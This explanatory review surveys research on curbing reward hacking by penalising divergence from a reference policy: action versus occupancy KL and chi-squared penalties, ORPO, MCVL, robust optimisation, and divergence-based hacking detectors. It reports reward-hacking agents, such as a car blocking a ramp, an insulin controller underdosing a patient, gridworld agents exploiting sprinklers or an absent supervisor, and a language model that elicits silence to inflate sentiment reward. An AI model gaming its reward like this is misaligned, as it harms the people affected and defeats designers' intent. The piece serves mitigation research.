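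| | Reference | Sluggish policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the poor state, per step | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Return | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| KL from the reference at one step in the poor state | 0 | 0.10 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Discounted total KL over the run | 0 | 9.1 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Total variation between state occupancies | 0 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The sluggish policy diverges from the reference by only 0.10 nats per step, but it spends 91 discounted steps in the poor state, so its total is about 9 nats. A total that large is compatible with almost any change in outcome. The best policy differs from the reference only once, so the discounted total ranks the two policies correctly.

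Laidlaw and colleagues need a slightly richer example to show that action-level penalties can fail even when they cover the whole run. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns the discounted average KL, which is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ. For any small numbers *c*₁ and δ and any large number *c*₂, they construct a task and a reference for which two things are true:

- Some policy has an average KL of at most *c*₁ from the reference, yet its return is lower by at least 1 − δ on a scale from 0 to 1.
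- Every optimal policy has an average KL of at least *c*₂.

The construction adds a choice between two actions in the good state. One gives a reward of 1 and the other slightly less, and the reference policy almost never takes the better one. An optimal policy must therefore differ from the reference at every step. With *c*₁ and δ at 0.1 and *c*₂ at 100, a policy that never leaves the poor state diverges from the reference by an average of 0.1 nats and loses the reference's whole return of 0.91, while an optimal policy must diverge by at least 100 nats.

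The result is less damaging than it sounds. In that example, a policy that leaves at once but otherwise acts like the reference raises the return from 0.91 to 0.95, with an average divergence of only about 0.01 nats. The 100 nats are needed only for the last 0.05. The harmful policy's average divergence is small, but its total is 21 nats, and in this construction the total can never fall below 2/δ, however small *c*₁ is.

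Averaging the divergence matters little if the designer tunes the penalty's weight, because within one task, dividing the divergence by 100 has the same effect as dividing its weight by 100. But at any weight, an action-level penalty counts disagreements that make little difference, like those in the good state, as heavily as disagreements that ruin the run.

### What closeness in occupancy guarantees

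Because a policy's return depends on its behaviour only through the occupancy measure, two policies with similar occupancy measures must have similar returns. Proposition 3.2 in the 2024 version puts this as a limit for every reward *R* between 0 and 1:

$$|J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)|\ \le\ \sum_{s,a}|\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)|$$

The right-hand side is twice the total variation distance. Subtracting ½ from every reward, as before, halves this limit, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for some reward the difference in return is at least as large as the halved limit. The total variation distance between two occupancy measures therefore equals the largest difference in return that any such reward could produce. In the two-state example, the state occupancies differ by 0.82 and the sluggish policy loses 0.82 of return.

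A designer can use this limit without knowing the true reward. If every reward-hacking policy loses more than some amount *C*, keeping the total variation between occupancies below *C* rules them all out. Xu, Li and Yu's corresponding limit for action probabilities is looser by a factor of 1/(1−γ). At a discount factor of 0.99, which all four simulations use, the designer would have to keep action probabilities 100 times closer to get the same guarantee.

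The reference policy can also be a poor guide in states it rarely reaches, especially if it was trained to imitate human behaviour. After one unusual action, matching its choices may no longer prevent harm.

### Correlated proxies and chi-squared divergence

A limit on occupancy restricts good and bad changes alike, and it makes no use of the proxy reward, which usually contains some information about what the designers want. *Correlated Proxies* measures that information by the correlation *r* between the proxy *R̃* and the true reward *R*:

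$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each state-action pair weighted by the share of time the reference spends there. The σ's are standard deviations under the same weights. The definition of a proxy requires only that *r* be positive, and the two rewards can disagree completely about situations the reference never reaches. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025), a short talk on the paper, describes the reference as the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning it.

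Many learned rewards meet the condition. If a learned reward's average squared error on the reference's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.8. But a high correlation doesn't prevent hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports hacking even though the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of its tests. Three of the simulations below come from that paper.

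To turn the correlation into a guarantee, the revised paper uses the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1$$

The chi-squared divergence equals the average probability ratio *P*/*Q* under the tested policy, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, which grows much more slowly than the ratio itself. In the earlier example of rare file deletions, the KL at each step was less than a third of the KL for raising an ordinary event from 50% to 60%. The chi-squared divergence is 1.0 for the deletion and 0.04 for the ordinary event, so by this measure the deletion is 25 times as large a change. Chi-squared therefore restrains a policy more strongly than KL does from making rare events more common. But it does not distinguish harmful events from harmless ones, and the harmless habitual synonym from the same example has a chi-squared divergence of 999.

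Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* then gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\right)$$

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference, in standard deviations. The designers want this gain but can't observe it. The first term in the large brackets is the gain in the proxy, which they can measure. The second term is the largest part of that proxy gain that could be spurious. It grows as the policy's occupancy measure moves away from the reference's, and it is zero when the correlation is perfect.

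The theorem follows from splitting the standardized proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Under the reference policy, the remainder has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(1−*r*²). A new policy can raise that mean by favouring states where the remainder is high, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise to √(1−*r*²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The rest of the proxy gain must come from the part that tracks the true reward.

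For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. With a chi-squared divergence of 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19 standard deviations. With a divergence of 5, the lower bound is −0.43, so the true reward could have fallen. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 2.8. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) later worked out the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their bound is slightly tighter, at 0.20 and −0.40 in the two cases, but it is positive for exactly the same policies.

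Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Theorem A.5 of their appendix that a penalty on action divergence can't give designers a comparable guarantee. The two toy machines in the section on imitation illustrate the obstacle, since no calculation based only on action probabilities can distinguish between the machine that recovers and the one that never does.

The guarantee requires the correlation *r*, which nobody can compute without the true reward. The theorem also guarantees nothing if the new policy visits a state that the reference never visits, because the divergence is then infinite.

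### Estimating occupancy with a second network

Action probabilities come straight from the policy, but the simulators have far too many states for anyone to tabulate the time spent in each. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference with a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Its input is one state-action pair, and its output is a score *d*. Training raises the score for pairs from the policy under training and lowers it for pairs from the reference, by minimizing

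$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\ln(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\big[\ln(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big]$$

The score that minimizes this sum is the logarithm of the new policy's occupancy divided by the reference's. If a pair takes up 3% of the new policy's time and 1% of the reference's, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. Averaging *d* over the new policy's behaviour gives the KL divergence between occupancy measures, and averaging *e*^*d* − 1 gives the chi-squared divergence.

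Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference, and record both.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets of recordings.
3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence from its scores.
4. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward at each recorded step, in proportion to the estimated occupancy ratio for that state and action.
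5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The chi-squared estimate uses the exponential of the discriminator's score, so one extreme score can dominate it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the penalty and drop the top and bottom 1% of scores when they estimate the divergence. Without the cap, training failed with numerical errors, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. In the glucose simulation, the discriminator's scores matched the correct log-ratios well.

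Liu and colleagues are less satisfied with the estimates. ORPO's policies still visited states and actions that the reference rarely or never reached, which they traced to a discriminator that received too few training updates in each round. Training it more thoroughly cut those visits sharply. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the scores stayed small for every policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network may still be undertrained there or may be unable to detect rare events. The second possibility would be a problem because the main advantage of chi-squared is its sensitivity to such events.

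### The simulations and their hacks

Pan and colleagues adapted existing simulators of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose by giving each an imperfect reward. Laidlaw and colleagues reused all three, with some changes, and added a small gridworld.

- **Traffic.** Cars merge from a ramp onto a busy highway, and the agent controls the acceleration of some of them. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. In the hack, a controlled car stops on the ramp and never merges. The many cars on the highway no longer have to slow down, so average speed rises while everyone behind the stopped car waits. The reference is a clone of a standard model of human driving.
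- **Blood glucose.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and the proxy is the cost of treatment, so the agent can score well by saving money at the patient's expense. The reference is a clone of a conventional insulin controller. Pan and colleagues had the rewards the other way round, with health risk as the proxy and cost left out.
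- **Pandemic.** The agent tightens or loosens a lockdown in response to test results. The proxy covers health and the economy but omits political cost. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier, before the public could see many people falling ill. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but real citizens might not have accepted it. The reference is a clone of several strategies, some of them used by real governments.
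- **Tomato watering.** A robot moves around a grid and earns true reward for watering tomatoes. At one square, a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, which gives a high proxy reward and no true reward. The reference learned from the true reward, but takes a random action 10% of the time to leave room for improvement.

The two measures disagree in the tomato grid. Laidlaw and colleagues used a small version of the grid to compute how far the reference is from a robot that waters well and from one that heads for the sprinkler. The sprinkler robot is closer by action KL, but the good robot is closer by occupancy, because it and the reference both spend most of their time watering.

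### What happened to the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies five times at each of many penalty weights. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight. Rewards for glucose and traffic are in thousands, and higher is always better. "State" penalties compare only the states that the policies visit, while "state-action" penalties also compare the actions they take there.

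| Training | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −58.4 | −1.47 | −10.24 | 7.62 |
| State chi-squared | −54.3 | −2.18 | −10.68 | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 7.32 |
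| State-action chi-squared | −47.5 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

The glucose simulation gives the clearest result. Without a penalty, the agent produced about eight times the reference's health risk. The best KL penalty on actions prevented this but left the patient no better off than under the reference. The chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward made possible. Nearly all of its advantage came from comparing occupancy instead of actions, which changed the result by about 25. Switching from KL to chi-squared changed it by only 1.4, whether the penalty compared actions or occupancy. Because the weights were tuned separately for each penalty, averaging over steps can't account for the gap.

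I suspect the difference comes from how the two hacks unfold. Each insulin dose can be slightly too small, and the effects build up in the patient's blood over hours.

 

By contrast, a car that stops on a ramp does something at every step that a human driver would almost never do, so comparing its actions with a human's reveals the difference immediately.

That would also explain why action penalties did well in traffic. Action KL reached −1.33 there, not far behind the best occupancy penalty, and action chi-squared reached −1.29. State-only chi-squared reached only −2.18, barely better than the reference. One possible reason is that the traffic reward depends on acceleration, which is the agent's action, and comparing states covers it only indirectly. The weights tested may also have been too far apart. At the next smaller weight, the state-only policy was still hacking, with a reward of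 −42.24, so a weight between the two might work better.

In the pandemic simulation, training on the true reward achieved −2.65, and agents trained with any of the penalties scored far worse. Stopping the unpenalized training at its best point gave −9.18, which was better than the result with any penalty, but choosing that point requires knowing the true reward.

The penalty weights in the table have the same problem, since Laidlaw and colleagues chose them by looking at the true reward. The 2024 version also tests a rule that a designer could follow without knowing the true reward, which is to raise the weight in stages and choose the one at which the divergence drops most sharply. With this rule, action KL gave a worse true reward than the reference in all four simulations. The two occupancy penalties beat the reference in every simulation except glucose, where they scored −158.7 and −181.7.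 Both glucose policies were therefore hacking by the paper's own definition, so its description of these results as close to the best achievable doesn't fit that case. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) later reported many cases in gridworld tests in which no weight works.

The 2024 version also tried the reverse approach, rewarding distance from a policy already known to hack. Occupancy distance did far better than action distance in traffic, scoring −1.07 against −58.23, and also did better in the tomato grid. But action KL did better in the pandemic simulation and scored −10.4 in glucose, higher than even training on the true reward. A policy can differ from a bad one in many ways, and the theory gives no reason to think the most distant policy is good. In glucose, moving away from a policy that gives little insulin probably just meant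 giving more.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the reference policy differently. They show a judge pairs of runs, one from the reference policy and one from a policy trained on the proxy reward, and ask which is better. They then correct the proxy reward, mainly by lowering it for steps that it overrated. On reward-hacking tests from Pan and colleagues, this needed far fewer judgements than learning a reward from scratch. The method treats a departure from the reference policy as a reason to ask for a judgement, so it does not penalise changes that turn out to be improvements.

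### Using divergence to detect reward hacking

A measure that fails as a training penalty might still be useful for detecting misaligned policies. Pan and colleagues had already proposed the task of deciding whether a policy has gone wrong, given a trusted policy of moderate quality. They wanted a way to detect this because reward hacking could appear abruptly, with little warning. In the traffic simulation, smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, and the true reward fell sharply.

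The 2024 version of the Laidlaw paper tests how well each divergence detects reward hacking. It splits every training run into ten segments and labels a segment as hacking if the policy earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the reference policy. It then scores each divergence by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hacking segment has a higher divergence than a randomly chosen segment without hacking. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

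| Divergence used as the alarm | Glucose | Pandemic | Tomato | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between action probabilities (KL) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Between occupancy measures (KL) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the glucose simulation, action KL misorders about one pair in five, compared with one in a hundred for occupancy KL. In the traffic simulation, the two measures score almost equally, which fits the good results of action penalties there. Even the lowest score for action KL is well above chance, so it carries information about hacking.

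These scores come from favourable conditions. The AUROC measures only how well the segments are ranked, and someone running an alarm would still need to choose a threshold without labelled examples. The segments also come from policies that pursued the proxy with no incentive to keep their occupancy measures close to the reference policy's while doing harm.

### Why the two levels coincide for chatbots

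Laidlaw and colleagues explain that, for a chatbot, penalizing action-level divergence is the same as penalizing divergence between occupancy measures. This is their explanation for why chatbot developers have long penalized action-level KL with reasonable success, which seems to conflict with the glucose results. In the usual setup, the prompt is the state, the whole reply is a single action, and the run then ends. The policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. Its occupancy measure is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the reply, and the prompt's probability cancels in any comparison with the reference. This holds for KL, chi-squared and every other divergence in the same family.

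Treating each token as a separate action doesn't change the conclusion for KL. The state is then all the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens can produce a given text. The probability of being in a state is therefore the product of the token probabilities that led to it, and the occupancy KL works out to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

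The right-hand side is the discounted sum of the action-level KL, without the averaging factor 1 − γ. An occupancy penalty on text therefore penalizes a harmless synonym at least as much as an action penalty does. Once the model has written "purchase" instead of "buy", every later state contains that word, so the two texts never reach the same state again.

Only the choice of divergence remains open for chatbots, and *Correlated Proxies* tests it on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy was a small reward model and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. The best median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, a small difference. Chi-squared was more dependable across the five training runs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its models beat the reference in 52% to 54% of comparisons. The KL models ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of the five had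 hacked its reward. (How a language model can spend a KL budget on an undesirable policy is the subject of a later section.)

In most other tasks, different sequences of actions can lead to the same state. A robot can reach a square by several routes, and a patient can reach the same glucose level after different doses. Once the routes meet again, state occupancy no longer reflects the differences between them. In the two-state example, the sluggish policy's discounted total KL is 9.1 nats, but the KL between the state occupancies is only 1.9 nats. Randomness in the environment can also make runs converge or diverge, whatever the policy does.

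For a software agent that works through many steps, whether comparing states differs from comparing actions depends on what its designers count as the state. If the state is the full transcript of commands and replies, different transcripts never lead to the same state. The environment's probabilities therefore cancel from the ratio of the two agents' occupancies, and the occupancy KL is again the discounted total of the action-level KL. If the state is the contents of the disk, two agents that type different commands but leave the same files are in the same state. Comparing occupancies has an advantage over comparing actions only if the description of the state leaves out harmless differences in how the agent got there.

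The glucose experiments in the 2024 version support this. By default, the discriminator received four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. It prevented hacking better when Laidlaw and colleagues withheld most of that history, and better still when they gave it only the glucose readings, which matter most to the patient's health. They used knowledge of the true reward to choose which features of the world to compare, and a designer may not always have that knowledge.

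Penalties on actions can still limit how far an agent strays. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, shows that keeping the KL from the reference below a fixed limit in every state also limits how far the distribution of visited states can drift. The limit on drift loosens with every step because a difference in one state changes which states come next. At 0.10 nats per step, the level in the two-state example, Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation of up to 0.22 at each step, and after five steps the accumulated limit exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation. *GUI-Libra* also notes that many recent training methods for language models drop the KL penalty to save computation.

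## Four gridworlds where distance from the reference misleads

The effect of an occupancy penalty depends heavily on its weight, and Laidlaw and colleagues found their best weights using the true reward. Some tasks may have no good weight. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (June 2026), Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski tested for this using gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square.

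The experiment compared three policies in each world. The frozen policy, which serves as the reference, learned in a safe version of the world with no way to hack the reward, and then stopped learning. The hacking policy learned from the observed reward in the full version, and the oracle policy learned there from the true reward. A penalty weight passes the test if the oracle outscores both other policies after the penalty for distance from the reference. The test is lenient because a real training run would have to find the oracle among all possible policies, not just these three.

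### The four worlds

Each world has an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. Two of the four come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of test worlds that use this design.

- In Box Moving, the agent moves up and down, and stepping on an arrow pushes a box in the arrow's direction. The designers want the box to go up. In the full version, a cell at the bottom pays an extra 5 whenever the agent presses it, but the agent keeps pushing the box down in the process. An honest agent can also improve in the full version, by alternating between two up-arrows.
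- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path to the goal crosses a cell that brings a punishment only if a supervisor is present. The agent can see whether one is, which happens in half of the runs. Leike and colleagues compare this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. The hidden score deducts the punishment either way. In the safe version, the supervisor is always there.
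- Tomato Watering resembles the tomato grid in the previous section, with a bucket in place of the sprinkler. The bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, and the safe version leaves it out.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent pushes objects into a goal area, where a diamond earns 1 per step and a rock costs 1. The full version adds a switch that changes the observed reward for rocks to 10. The designers still want diamonds.

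### What the penalty weight has to achieve

Write *J* for a policy's observed return, *D* for the distance between its occupancy measure and the frozen policy's, and λ for the penalty weight. Each policy's score is *J* − λ*D*. The subscripts *O*, *H* and *F* stand for the oracle, hacking and frozen policies. The frozen policy is at distance zero from itself, so the oracle outscores it if

$$J_O-\lambda D_O>J_F,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda<\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}$$

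The weight must therefore be small enough for the improvement to be worth its distance. To outscore the hacking policy, the oracle needs

$$\lambda\,(D_H-D_O)>J_H-J_O$$

The right-hand side is normally positive because the hacking policy was trained on the observed reward. If the hack is further from the reference than the oracle is, the weight must exceed (*J*_H − *J*_O)/(*D*_H − *D*_O); otherwise, no positive weight is enough.

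When the hack has the highest observed return and the oracle beats the frozen policy, the two requirements reduce to one:

$$\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}>\frac{J_H-J_F}{D_H}$$

The oracle has to gain more observed reward per unit of distance than the hack does. This condition does not involve the true reward, so good behaviour may not meet it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the frozen policy has an observed return of 10, the oracle 14 and the hack 30, and that the oracle and the hack are both at distance 2.

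| Penalty weight | Frozen | Oracle | Hack | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 30 | Hack |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 28 | Hack |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 20 | Hack |
| 12 | 10 | −10 | 6 | Frozen |

The oracle never comes first, because the hack wins at every weight below 10 and the frozen policy wins at every weight above it. Doubling the hack's distance to 4 would not help, since the hack would still gain 5 per unit of distance, compared with the oracle's 2. The hack would have to be more than five times as far away as the oracle for any weight to put the oracle first.

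### Results over ten seeds

Opryshko and colleagues trained value functions, which estimate the return from each action in each state, and turned them into policies in two ways. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, with higher-valued actions getting more. A near-greedy policy picks at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes the highest-valued action. They estimated returns and occupancies from 1,000 runs of each policy and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of seeds in which some weight passed the test.

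| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Absent Supervisor is probably the easiest case because the frozen policy has already learned to avoid the punishment cell. The oracle behaves similarly, so it stays close to the reference while the hack moves away from it. In Rocks and Diamonds, a rock gives ten times the reward of a diamond once the agent has flipped the switch, which can outweigh the penalty for moving far from the reference.

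The percentages depend a good deal on the test setup. Changing only the kind of policy derived from the same value functions raises Box Moving from 0% to 60%. Even 60% may overstate what a designer could achieve, because the passing weight can differ from seed to seed. The occupancy estimates are least reliable for states that the reference rarely visits, and those states matter most to both distances.

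Opryshko and colleagues also did not train the rival method in full. Full training could produce a fourth policy, perhaps one that achieves part of the oracle's improvement. It succeeded in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato grid, but their reference was already good at watering. The gridworld results are best read as evidence that sometimes no suitable weight exists, and they provide little information about how often that happens in larger tasks.

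### Judging an experience by what the agent would learn from it

The same paper proposes an alternative, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which does not measure distance at all. It checks each new experience, meaning one step with its observed reward, before the agent may learn from it. In the gridworlds, the procedure is as follows:

1. If the observed reward is within 0.05 of what the agent's reward model predicts, store the experience without further checks.
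2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent and train each for 5,000 updates, one with the new experience in every batch and one without it.
3. Run both resulting policies 20 times for 30 steps, from the same starting states.
4. Score the runs with the agent's current reward model and value function.
5. Keep the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, discard it and restart the run.

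In Box Moving, the copy that learns from the bottom cell goes back to press it again and pushes the box down. The current reward model has learned to reward moving the box up, so this copy scores lower and the agent discards the experience. When the extra 5 is at the top instead, collecting it doesn't interfere with the box, so MCVL keeps the experience and learns the best policy. A simpler rule that discarded every surprising reward also discarded useful experience and never reached the best policy.

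The long forecast matters because a single update hardly changes behaviour. Comparing the policy before and after one update therefore did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the behaviour changes, the value function already assigns the hack a higher value.

MCVL performed about as well as the oracle in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks, while ordinary training led to reward hacking. In the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

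These results depend on starting data that contain no hacking. In the gridworlds, the data came from the safe versions. In the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they seldom trigger the hack. Without such data, MCVL did no better than ordinary training in Box Moving, but 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for every seed to succeed. If the starting data already reward the wrong behaviour, more of it will pass the check. Tomato Watering also needed a simulation for step 3 that tracks which tomatoes are really wet.

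Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimate of each policy's true return is off by at most ε, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The threshold is 2ε because the two estimates can err in opposite directions by ε each. With their gridworld settings and an exact simulation, ε is at most 15.7 times the reward model's largest error plus 0.21 times the value function's largest error. The bound uses the largest errors anywhere, including in unfamiliar states like those around the bucket. In Absent Supervisor, raising the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten made detection less consistent, even though the change was purely visual.

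The starting data may account for much of the success. When Opryshko and colleagues dropped the check and trained on a reward model frozen after the hack-free phase, the agent still matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, however, nine of ten seeds did worse than the worst oracle run. The frozen policy in the feasibility test came from the same kind of hack-free training, so the two approaches differ mainly in whether they use that training to provide behaviour to stay close to or a way to score results.

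### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues keep the distance penalty but choose it differently. They train the policy to do as well as possible in the worst case mentioned in the previous section, under the least favourable true reward with a given correlation *r*. With rewards measured in standard deviations and the reference at zero, the quantity to maximize is

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})-g^2}$$

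Here *g* is the policy's gain in the proxy reward. Gaining *g* requires a chi-squared divergence of at least *g*², so the formula penalizes only the divergence above that minimum. With a correlation of 0.8 and a gain of 1, a divergence of 1 incurs no penalty and the guaranteed improvement is 0.8, whereas the earlier figure for a divergence of 2 was 0.20.

The derivation also shows why distance appears in the formula. After allowing for the proxy, the worst reward is lowest wherever the new policy spends much more time than the reference did, so every departure from the reference that the proxy gain does not account for counts as harm. That is a sensible precaution for a designer who knows only the correlation, but it treats a real improvement that the proxy does not measure like a hack.

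In the table, "penalty" is Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy method and "robust" is the new method. Glucose rewards are in thousands. The worst-case columns exclude runs that reach states the reference never visited, where the worst case has no limit.

| Task | True reward, reference | True reward, penalty | True reward, robust | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
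| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The robust method improves the worst case in every setting, but it lowers true reward for traffic, tomatoes and the language model. The reference policy scores zero on the worst-case measure and every trained policy in the table scores below zero, so using the reference policy would have been safer by the measure that the robust method is designed to maximize.

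A variant does better by also assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as vehicle speed or the number of infections, with unknown weights. A policy that leaves the average of every feature unchanged then loses no reward relative to the reference, however differently it behaves. Under this assumption, the worst case was better than the reference by 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. But the guarantee covers only rewards built from the listed features. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the same policies on the true reward's features, which include commuting time and political cost, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

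Designers also have to choose *r*. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so, but they suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of situations where someone can supply the true reward. In the tomato grid, training with *r* at 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, but training with *r* at 0.7 gave only 0.16, far below the reference.

### When the reference is weak

The quality of the reference limits how well any of these penalties can work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that if the reference performs poorly, a strong penalty keeps the new policy's performance near that level, while a weak one lets the policy exploit the proxy again.

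Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best policy averages 0.9 per step. If the reference averages 0.85, then by the total variation bound from the previous section, the best policy could be as little as 0.05 away, and limiting the distance to 0.05 also limits any loss relative to the reference to 0.05. If the reference averages 0.3, the best policy is at least 0.6 away, and a limit loose enough to allow it does not rule out a policy that averages 0.

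Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested penalties with weak reference policies, including one for a tomato grid, which had learned to water only three of the nine tomatoes. They favored the penalties by using the true reward to choose the type of distance and the weight. The resulting policies still did worse than those trained on a proxy that they had repaired using comparisons between pairs of runs. Replacing the reference with the latest policy after each round did not substantially improve two related methods that learn from such comparisons.

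Their repair method, by contrast, worked about as well with a randomly initialized reference, because it does not keep the policy near the reference. A simulated judge with access to the true reward compared the runs in these experiments.

In a hypothetical tomato grid, the reference never leaves the central room, and two identical doors lead to rooms of the same shape. One room contains six dry tomatoes and the other contains the bucket. One policy spends half its time in the tomato room, and another makes the same movements in the bucket room. Swapping the two rooms' labels turns one policy's occupancy measure into the other's without changing the reference's, so both policies are equally far from the reference by total variation, KL and chi-squared divergence. A penalty on any of these distances, whatever its weight, therefore lowers both policies' scores equally, and the bucket policy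 scores higher because its proxy reward is higher.

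## A language model that learned to stay silent: spending a fixed divergence budget

Designers can fix the total divergence for a run in advance, instead of tuning a penalty weight, and let training determine where in the run to use it. Cohen and colleagues tried this with a language model in 2024 and found that a budget that looked tiny per token was enough to change the whole conversation.

### The silent teacher

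Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's side of a conversation. An agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's side. After each of the student's replies, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The reference policy was Mixtral writing the teacher's lines without further training.

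A cheerful student is a plausible sign of good teaching as long as the teacher behaves roughly like the teachers in ordinary text. But an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and rewards add up over the conversation. A warm exchange that took 60 tokens could earn at most 1, while six silent exchanges of 10 tokens each would earn 3.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty on the KL divergence at each token, but had trouble finding a suitable weight. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When the weight was large enough to prevent this, the agent never started to improve.

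They therefore built the limit into the agent. At each token, its network proposes new probabilities and chooses what fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program mixes the proposal with Mixtral's probabilities until the KL divergence at that token matches the chosen amount. After the agent picks a token, the program deducts from the budget the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for that token to Mixtral's. For example, a token with a probability of 50% under the agent and 1% under Mixtral uses ln 50, or 3.9 nats.

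The budget for a whole conversation started at zero and rose gradually during training to either 10 or 20 nats. There were three runs with a budget of 20 and four with a budget of 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

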